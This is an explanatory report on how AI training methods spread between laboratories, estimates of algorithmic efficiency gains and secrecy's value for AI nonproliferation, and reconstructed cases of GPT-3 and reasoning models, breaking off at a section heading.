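# How AI training methods spread between laboratories, and whether nonproliferation must restrict ideas

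## What algorithmic insights are and how they travel

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek, employ researchers to find such improvements. They publish some and try to keep others secret, because a rival who learns a good one can get more out of the same computers. A government that wants to prevent certain groups or countries from obtaining dangerous AI can restrict the hardware. It is harder to determine whether it must also restrict the ideas, and the answer depends a good deal on what the ideas are and how they spread.

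The most careful definition of an algorithmic insight comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. It covers any novel technique, method or design know-how that improves a system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or the like, whether as a bare idea or a working implementation. It excludes chips, raw datasets and finished models. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for correcting a neural network after its errors), unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. The definition is broad enough to include both a clever way of wording a prompt and a new architecture on which a whole industry comes to rely, so a proposal to "protect algorithmic insights" may mean very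 different things depending on which insights it covers.

RAND's three groups follow the life of a model:

- **Training.** The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. Earlier networks processed text one word after another. The transformer relates all the words of a passage to each other at once, a job that many chips can share.
- **Post-training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that score well.
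- **Inference**, meaning the running of a finished model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks the draft, which takes less time than having the large model write every word itself.

Writers on AI usually name three inputs: algorithms, compute (the chips and the calculations they perform), and data (the text and other material from which a model learns). Talent belongs on the list too, because finding algorithmic insights and making them work takes skills that few people have. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that the researchers who matter to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

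Compute and algorithms multiply. If a new method reaches the same result with half the calculations, its owner is roughly in the position of someone who has twice the chips. The usual measure of this is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

But a laboratory that gives away chips has fewer left, whereas one that gives away a method can still use it. The laboratory loses its lead over the recipient, which may be worth a fortune, but its own models train as well as before. Theft differs in the same way. The owner of stolen chips can see that they are gone, but nothing is missing after someone copies a file or memorizes a formula.

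AI laboratories make large claims about how valuable a short piece of text can be. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, and he did not name such a secret. The figure is a round number from an interested party, though nothing about algorithmic insights makes it absurd.

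### Insights and model weights

Most discussion of AI theft has been about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They sit in one very large file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without further research. Because the owner knows where the file is, an earlier RAND study of weight security could simply recommend keeping weights on servers and off laptops.

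No such rule is available for insights. Researchers keep code on their own hard drives and in shared repositories, share findings in documents and messages, and hold much of the rest in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights completely is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible, because the people who use them every day need to see them.

Weights and insights also differ in what a thief gains. Stolen weights give an immediate capability, fixed at the level of one model, while a stolen insight gives none at first but may improve every model the thief trains from then on. RAND uses RLHF as an example. A rival that obtained the core of it before its inventors described it publicly would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have made each of its later language models markedly more usable.

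This advantage is limited, according to the same source, because a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone who has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, or who can sell it to someone who does. The history of RLHF supports this. Christiano and colleagues published the basic method in 2017, and OpenAI's paper on using it to make a language model follow instructions dates from 2022. During those five years anyone could read the idea, but few had a language model worth applying it to. A leaked insight therefore most helps those already close behind the leading developers, while a leaked weight file can also help people who are nowhere near the frontier.

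A model's weights can reveal some of the innovations used to produce them, and nobody can run the weights without knowing the model's architecture. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, therefore gives away part of its method even if it never publishes the training recipe.

### What makes an insight easy to lose

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties. The first four affect how easily an insight gets out, and the last two affect how much anyone would want it.

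How easily an insight spreads depends partly on its size. If a tuning trick takes only a few sentences to explain, one person can memorise it and take it to another laboratory. A custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to memorise. The spread also depends on how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A small team can keep some insights secret, but many techniques are useless until engineers and technical support staff across the company apply them, and any of those people could disclose them.

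An insight's medium determines what kind of spying would work, but most insights exist in more than one. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a spy could get it by hacking, by stealing documents or by talking to a developer socially. For this reason, the RAND paper does not match particular safeguards to particular types of insight.

Observability is the degree to which outsiders can detect an insight from the finished product. Some training tricks leave no visible sign. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, are at the other extreme. Once one is on sale, every competitor knows that the approach works. News of this kind is an *existence proof*. Rivals learn from it that a method exists and roughly where to look, but not the method itself.

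An insight's value depends partly on its transferability, which is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Transferability can be hard to predict. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) in which several of the most consequential innovations brought a different benefit at small scale than at large scale, so a method that helps greatly in a giant training run may do much less for a recipient with a modest cluster. Value also depends on shelf life, which is determined by how soon a better technique replaces the insight and how soon another laboratory discovers it independently. RAND researchers suppose that some advantages last only weeks and others years, which is surely right but not very informative.

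Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily the easiest to guard. Their example is the transformer, which is conceptually compact and which, according to participants in their expert workshop, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The participants may be right, but they were mostly security specialists judging a technique that its inventors had in fact published. An overheard call would convey the idea, but getting it to work in a training run on thousands of chips is a separate accomplishment.

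### Know-how that travels with people

That accomplishment rests partly on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often could not fully write down. An experienced engineer may make a good guess at why a training run is going wrong but be able to explain only some of the reasoning behind it. A newcomer learns the rest by working alongside the engineer for some months. Nobody can steal this kind of knowledge by copying documents.

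Some knowledge is unwritten without being tacit, such as knowledge of which ideas failed. Scher notes that experienced practitioners report that many ideas which do well in small experiments scale poorly, and that finding the promising ones takes larger and more expensive tests. A laboratory that has paid for those tests knows which published techniques to ignore. An employee could put most of that knowledge in an email. It tends to stay unwritten because there is little reason to write up a failure, but a rival could learn it from an employee in casual conversation.

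Employees take either kind with them when they leave. In law, a trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that trade secret protection does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. A company may be able to stop a departing researcher from taking the code, but it has no such claim on the researcher's judgement.

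It is hard to say how much of the craft of AI is strictly tacit. Code is an unusually complete written record, because a training script runs when given the right hardware and data, while an engineering drawing still leaves someone to build the machine. This suggests that written material conveys more in AI than in many laboratory sciences. The balance may also shift if AI systems do more of the research, since anyone with a model's weights can copy its skills, unlike an engineer's. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any international agreement takes effect.

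### The channels

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts on how AI technology spreads, lists open publication, replication, theft and information leaks among the mechanisms. When considering controls, it helps to distinguish whether each channel carries the news that a method works, a written description of the method, or the practical skill to make it work.

| Channel | Mainly carries | How |
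|---|---|---|
| Papers | The written method, with the news that it works | Anyone can read them; authors may omit details and failed attempts |
| Conferences | The news, and parts of the method | Talks, and the questions people ask afterwards |
| Hiring | The working skill, plus whatever the person remembers | The new employee applies it and teaches colleagues |
| Conversation | The news, and any method short enough to say aloud | Friends at rival firms, former colleagues, strangers with a purpose |
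| Product behaviour | The news, and clues to the method | Rivals study a model's answers, speed and price |
| Theft | The written method | Intruders or insiders copy code and documents |

These are tendencies. An insider who copies files and then joins a competitor brings both the written method and the skill to use it, which is presumably worse for the former employer than losing either alone. Rivals can also train their own model on a product's outputs, rather than only study the product. This practice, called distillation, transfers the model's behaviour but not the training method that produced it.

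Several of the channels through which algorithmic insights spread hardly matter for weights, because nobody can memorize a weight file. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's earlier catalogue of threats to weights to cover insights, they had to add six routes, including former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, and reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder.

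A second laboratory may also find the same method with no leak from the first. This is independent rediscovery, though from outside it looks like the method spread through a channel. Two companies may draw on the same published work, face the same problem and reach the same answer. A shared method is therefore weak evidence of a leak, and some insights would still appear where a government did not want them even if it closed every channel in the table.

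### Nonproliferation, chips and ideas

A nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, export controls and inspections that states use to try to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. The model is the control of nuclear weapons, where restrictions on knowledge came early. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld results from publication before the Second World War because they feared Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. The US Atomic Energy Act later made information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, a doctrine known as "born secret".

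AI controls, by contrast, act mainly on chips. The latest American example is a rule the Commerce Department released in November 2026. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that those centres will sell large volumes of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule closes a gap that let Chinese firms rent access abroad to chips they could not import, but it does not restrict what users of those chips know.

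Chips are a practical place to start because they are physical objects and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher says chips and the data centres that house them are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. But he also argues that a halt to AI development that controlled only compute would not hold, because progress would continue through better algorithms and data. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accordingly lists protecting algorithmic insights, along with securing model weights, among the ways to limit proliferation.

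Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure, and that guarding them would delay a forbidden project at first but give no lasting assurance that it had not advanced. Yet capability depends on the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and a limit on chips restricts only the first. If methods keep improving and keep reaching the people the limit is meant to constrain, the same number of chips will produce more capability each year. Does a regime against the spread of dangerous AI also have to restrict ideas, and could it?

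## What models say a leaked idea is worth

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a method's value can be measured in chips. A laboratory with 10,000 chips and a secret method that halves the computation needed for training has the same effective compute as a rival with 20,000 chips and no such method. If the rival learns the method, its 20,000 chips do the work of 40,000, and the laboratory then has half the rival's effective compute.

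Estimating the value of a real leak requires knowing how much efficiency the leaked methods add and how long they would have stayed exclusive without the leak. Researchers have published many estimates of the efficiency gain, but most are unreliable. Estimates of how long methods stay exclusive rest mainly on arithmetic with assumed rates, though they are still useful.

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they usually estimate how much of the rise in capability extra compute would have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists similarly attribute to technology whatever growth labour and capital do not explain. The share attributed to algorithms therefore also includes the effects of anything else that changed over the period, above all the training data.

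### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, which most writers round to 3x. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first large training run, and predates reasoning models.

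Their model also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called this clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. He reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is a particular problem for studying leaks because it rules out secrets.

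Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another way. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three such families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. On average k came to 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly saving in compute is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. One Llama family by itself gives 4x, another 5x and the newest 20x, and the full range runs from 1x (no progress at all) to 50x.

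The highest of the prominent estimates, 16x to 60x a year, measures a different quantity, catch-up, which is how much less compute the next developer needs to reach a capability once somebody else has reached it. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. For each of a series of scores on a composite index, Scher plotted the models that reached the score with record low compute and fitted a line through them. The median slope gives 16x a year, and a mean weighted by his judgement of which score levels were most reliable gives nearly 60x.

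The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports estimates for individual levels ranging from 2x to 30,000x a year. A critic in the comments objected that such a spread discredits the method, and that newer models may score well partly because developers train them towards the tests. But the critic and Scher disagree more about the method than about the rate of progress. When asked for a forecast, the critic expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in a year. Scher's all-things-considered estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

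A catch-up figure includes the help a follower gets from the leader's finished model. Distillation lets a small model reach a given score cheaply because someone else paid to train the large one. Catch-up figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how soon a capability spreads, but they overstate what the follower could do with ideas alone.

Other methods give lower numbers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x a year, based on the cost of running models at a given test score after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6x when data and model size stay fixed. Ho's current best guess is 10x, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. These sources are also not fully independent, because Ho led two of the studies and wrote the newsletter that evaluates them,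 and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI.

### How much of the gain is ideas

If training became 10 times more efficient every year, it would be a million times more efficient after six years. Ho points out that almost six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, but the two designs do not look a million times different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with a publicly known model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved compute efficiency by 1.57x a year. This is well below the usual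 estimates, and Patel and Han attribute the gap partly to the small scale of their runs. They add that better recipes also kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit their test could not measure.

If this holds at larger scales, a leak of methods would be worth less than the yearly figures suggest. But data and ideas are hard to separate. The better 2025 text came largely from better filtering, and a filtering technique, unlike a raw dataset, is an algorithmic insight. A departing employee can describe the technique without taking any of the text.

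### Leads and limits

For any assumed rate, the time that efficiency gains take to reach a given multiple is

years = log(multiple) ÷ log(yearly gain)

If efficiency triples every year, a laboratory that withholds all its insights for 2.1 years can do as much with its chips as a rival using the old methods could do with ten times as many. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft of insights could compress years of progress. In this example, a rival that stole all the insights at the end of the 2.1 years would erase the tenfold advantage at once.

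The same formula shows what happens to a limit on training compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. The last column below gives the time until 10^24 operations are enough.

| Yearly gain | Whose estimate | Tenfold advantage after | 10^26 falls to 10^24 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
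| 16x | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted mean | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A fixed training limit of, say, 10^25 operations would prevent dangerous models at first but not later. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and developers could eventually train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor or, in the extreme case, on a single consumer graphics chip.

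However, a developer benefits from falling compute requirements only if it knows the methods that lowered them. A developer confined to today's methods will still need 10^26 operations four years from now, so leaks and publication are what weaken the limit for outsiders.

The calculation overstates the benefit of secrecy, though, because it assumes a laboratory could have withheld every gain. If half of the yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from published work, withholding the rest produces a tenfold advantage after 4.2 years instead of 2.1. Outsiders also make some progress of their own.

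### Who gains when a method spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance, including for the largest investors. In the paper's formal model, an investment i buys f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce performance p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Either function can improve. Cheaper hardware and better methods together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

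Suppose a leader has 10^26 operations, a follower has 10^24, and a capability needs 10^25 with current methods, so only the leader has it. Both then learn a method that makes training ten times more efficient. The follower's effective compute rises to 10^25, and it acquires the capability. The leader's effective compute rises to 10^27, which keeps it ahead by a factor of 100 and lets it train models that nobody has trained before.

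This example follows the basic version of the model, in which everyone gets the new method. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may develop proprietary methods and pull further ahead. If the leader in the example keeps the method secret, its advantage grows to a factor of 1,000. A later leak returns the advantage to a factor of 100 and gives the follower the capability. The leak helps only the follower, since the leader already had the method, whereas a new method that everyone shares helps both.

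How much the leader's continuing advantage helps depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues think leaders could use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that in biotechnology, attack may be much easier than defence, and a better model may not protect anyone. The advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Some tasks, such as helping someone make a particular weapon, require a fixed level of capability. For these, a state that wants to prevent proliferation has to care about what the follower can do, however far ahead the leader is.

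### Gains that need many chips

The calculations so far assume that a method gives the leader and the follower the same multiple. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same result. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The complete modern design was 7.9x more compute-efficient than a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type of language model that preceded the transformer, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7x. A laboratory that steals several methods therefore can't assume that their reported gains will multiply.

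The usual 3x a year implies a total gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, so most of it was missing from the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues went on to train LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. At one level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a better level 29 times. They extrapolated the trend to a large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

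| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352x |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7x |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x |
| All together | about 3,360x |

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total efficiency gain comes from the transformer and the change in the balance between model size and data, and both gains depend on the size of the training run. The change of balance is simple enough for anyone to remember. Laboratories had followed a rule that favoured larger models, and in 2022 researchers showed that model size and data should grow equally as compute grows. But the two rules give nearly the same efficiency in the range where the old rule was tested, so a recipient working at that scale would gain little from the leak.

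*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the point. In its model, capability equals training compute (T) times the quality of the algorithms (A) until A reaches T, then stays at T². A developer whose algorithms have already reached that limit gains nothing from better ones until it buys more chips. Real methods surely do not behave so neatly, but the model shows how a developer could steal all of a rival's algorithms and gain almost nothing from them.

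A recipient with few chips also has trouble telling good ideas from bad, because it cannot run the large tests this requires. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods hurt performance at small scale but help at large scale.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Ho, reviewing an earlier version, described the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude as heroic. The work also omits post-training. Its efficiency estimates depend heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one modern improvement appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. Every serious rival already has the transformer, so the huge multiples in the table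 don't show how much a rival would gain from the next leak.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closer to measuring what rivals do not share. It compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and divides the differences in their test performance among compute, progress common to the field, and advantages specific to a developer. Common progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period, while the training compute of the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, so a rival that learned every secret but could not buy the chips would have stayed well behind.

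Below the frontier, some developers of smaller models got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small developers gain least from new algorithms, because they studied the design and scaling of pre-trained networks. The developer advantages in the 2026 study include fine-tuning, good datasets, engineering skill and the use of larger models as teachers, so the 61x does not measure the value of a single secret method. Microsoft has by far the largest advantage, about 60x, and its Phi models are a standard example of heavy use of synthetic text. DeepSeek's advantage is 2.3x, which is surprisingly low for a company known for efficiency. Models from the same company also varied by a factor of 41, which suggests that the study's estimates reflect a good deal besides know-how.

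On balance, a recipient with few chips should gain more from learning how to choose data and refine small models than from learning how to run very large training jobs. How much this matters for proliferation depends on which models have the dangerous capability. Chips are the main barrier while only frontier models have it, but know-how makes up more and more of the barrier once smaller models can reach it.

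### How long a secret lasts

A rival can obtain a secret method through a leak or by independent rediscovery. If each happens at a constant rate, and neither affects the other, the average time for which the owner has the method to itself is

average exclusivity = 1 ÷ (leak rate + rediscovery rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory would keep a method to itself for 24 months on average if only leaks could spread it, and for 12 months if only rediscovery could. The rates add up to 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8 a month, so with both, exclusivity lasts eight months on average.

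| Case | Leaks | Rediscoveries | Average exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | one per 24 months | one per 12 months | 8 months |
| Leaks halved | one per 48 months | one per 12 months | 9.6 months |
| Leaks ended | none | one per 12 months | 12 months |
| Rare rediscovery | one per 24 months | one per 60 months | 17 months |
| Rare rediscovery, leaks ended | none | one per 60 months | 60 months |

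In the starting case, security that halves leaks gains less than seven weeks, and perfect security gains four months. Where rediscovery is rare, perfect security gains three and a half years. Secrecy is therefore much more useful for ideas that others are unlikely to find on their own.

The size of the lead that secrecy gives depends on the estimate of yearly progress. If methods improve steadily at 3x a year and every improvement starts out secret, eight months of exclusivity gives the owner an efficiency lead of about 2.1x, and twelve months gives 3x. Ending all leaks, which would extend exclusivity from eight months to twelve, would therefore give the owner about 44% more effective compute relative to the rival. At 60x a year, the leads are about 15x and 60x, and ending leaks would give the owner nearly four times as much. Someone who believes the high estimates has much more reason to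 pay for security, even if secrets last no longer.

None of the assumptions is quite true. The rates of rediscovery and leaking are unlikely to be constant, because a method becomes easier to find as related work appears and easier to leak as more employees use it. The two routes are also not independent, since evidence that a method works, from a rumour or a public product, speeds up rediscovery. The model ends exclusivity when the first rival gets the method, but a nonproliferation regime is meant to stop particular recipients, who may be much slower than the best-placed competitor. The model also treats having the method as using it, so it omits the months a recipient spends making the method work.

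Most importantly, the leak rate is an input to the formula, so calculation can't show whether one leak per 24 months is realistic or wrong by a factor of ten. Estimating the rate requires evidence about what has happened, such as how long rivals took to replicate known systems, where researchers moved and what thieves took.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can carry out research would probably raise the rediscovery rate. A laboratory could try many more ideas in a month, and competitors using similar systems on the same published literature may well arrive at similar ideas. Doubling the rediscovery rate in the starting case, to one per six months, cuts exclusivity from 8 months to 4.8. Ending leaks would then extend exclusivity only to six months, a gain of about five weeks, compared with four months in the starting case.

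There are already some signs of faster work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running index of the group's research, includes a July 2026 analysis of contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This measures software output, which is very different from the rate at which one laboratory rediscovers another's secrets.

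A lack of chips could hold the rediscovery rate down, because a rival needs them to test its automated researchers' suggestions at the scale where they matter. In another report on the same index, Phil Trammell argues that progress may be limited even with millions of virtual researchers, because somebody or something has to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Patel and Han relay a more optimistic view from Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by simple trial. If so, data methods would be among the first secrets to lose their value.

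The companies that build the best research systems may also keep them in-house. A leader could then produce new methods faster than outsiders rediscover the old ones, and its lead would grow even though each secret lasted less time. A leak would be worth more to the recipient, who would have no comparable system for finding the same results.

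## Two reconstructed cases: GPT-3 and reasoning models

Researchers have left enough of a record to reconstruct how two OpenAI advances reached rival laboratories. The first is GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and the second is the reasoning model, which it introduced with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI published a paper explaining how it had made GPT-3 but did not release the weights. For o1, it released neither the weights nor the method. Rivals caught up in both cases, and they did so faster with o1, even though OpenAI had disclosed less about it.

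### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier wrote *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He spent about 500 hours on it, mostly between April and August 2022. He reconstructed the history of nine models, including GPT-3, from public documents, and consulted about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Seven of the nine models were "GPT-3-like", which he defined as predicting text piece by piece, using the whole network for every piece, and taking at least 10^23 operations to train.

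The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, from DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London. By Cottier's dating, DeepMind produced it in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish it for another year. The first equally good model that outsiders could obtain was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's standard for "equally good". Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier guessed that hundreds to thousands could get access.

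Which of these dates counts as the spread of GPT-3 depends on what has to spread. Cottier distinguishes several mechanisms:

- **Open publication.** The developer makes the model, code or data public, or lets someone else do so.
- **Replication.** Another developer trains a model with an identical architecture from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance.
- **Incremental research.** Another developer changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better model.

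Companies produced nine GPT-3-like models by incremental research before Meta replicated GPT-3 with OPT-175B. A company that spends millions of dollars on a training run would rather beat a competitor's model than match it. Only Meta and EleutherAI, an independent collective, set out to copy GPT-3. EleutherAI could not get enough chips and ended up with a much smaller model. The first copy took almost two years, but a competitor had the capability within seven months, so a government worried about capability should use the seven-month figure.

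### What held the followers back

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle, followed by machine learning and engineering skill. He estimates that the average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. He acknowledges that salaries are a poor measure of how hard it is to find the right people, so the ratio probably exaggerates how much greater an obstacle compute is than skill.

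| Estimate | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, with trials and experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost fell partly because the chips Meta used were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Published know-how and free software for large training runs also made the job easier.

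Skill and compute can partly substitute for each other. Cottier thinks a developer with about $10 million for compute could have managed with around four people who had two years' experience of training large models between them, because it could afford some failed runs. With just $2 million, it would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

Getting the ideas was not among the main obstacles, because the followers already had them. In all of Cottier's cases, the developers published details of the architecture, the training process and the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training starts). Because the study shows what limits diffusion only when methods are public, it can't show that secrecy about methods would have made no difference.

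There are some estimates of how much individual disclosures helped, and they are modest. Cottier estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters saves 8% of the compute needed for a replication. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, presumably because Meta had more engineers to write its own. If this is typical, withholding details mostly delays groups that were already behind.

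OpenAI's leading rivals, DeepMind and Google, had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3 before it appeared, but in Cottier's view they did not appreciate how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. GPT-3 demonstrated both, and would have done so to some degree even if OpenAI had published only the results.

### Publicity and delay

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models. The paper alone created little of this publicity. OpenAI released it without the blog post that usually accompanied its big results, and Google searches for GPT-3 rose sharply only seven or eight weeks later, when early users began posting demonstrations of the model writing software.

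His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work of DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. The calculation started from a different quantity, how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people in the field would have expected:

| Basis of the estimate | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | 2 | 50% |
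| A remark by one researcher | 12 | 20% |
| Weighted average | 11 | |

Cottier then lowered the figure from 11 months to six, because a former Google engineer had told him that GPT-3 was impressive rather than surprising and because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He gave the most weight to an estimate that he called less rigorous than the one above it. The six-month figure therefore rests mainly on his informed judgement, not on the arithmetic.

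DeepMind's earlier work is the main complication. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but that DeepMind was already working on larger language models. Cottier concludes that independent rediscovery was not a significant factor in the spread of GPT-3-like models. Gopher looks to me like a mixed case, or at least the published facts do not rule that out, because DeepMind might have built a similar model in 2021 even if it had heard nothing from OpenAI.

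Developers also held papers back. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. Both figures allow about three months for writing up a finished model. Meta, which wanted OPT-175B to be available, took four months to publish it, so the deliberate delays may have been slightly shorter than Cottier estimates. Cottier believes the delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much. If rivals were waiting mainly for the news that scale worked, OpenAI's delay could have held them up by as much as four months.

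He also warned that secrecy about methods would matter more than it had for GPT-3 if training became cheap while developers kept their models closed. Reasoning models came closer to that situation.

### From DeepSeekMath to o1 and R1

Developers had known since 2022 that asking a language model to think step by step improved its answers. The newer idea behind reasoning models was to make them good at such thinking through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

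| Date | Release | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | A cheap reinforcement learning algorithm, with its formula |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | That reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model |
| Late 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba | The weights of a smaller reasoning model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | Two accounts of training; R1's weights |
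| March 2025 | DAPO | Code, data and several missing details |

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters. Scores on four English and Chinese mathematics tests rose by four to six points, a useful gain but not one that would have alarmed a government.

When OpenAI announced o1, it attributed the model's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that scores rose both with more training and with more time to think. It did not release the algorithm or the training problems, and it showed users only a summary of the model's raw reasoning.

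Four months later, two Chinese companies published accounts of their own reasoning models. Moonshot AI described Kimi k1.5 in *Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs*. DeepSeek described its model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper it has since expanded considerably. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model's weights.

### How group relative policy optimization works

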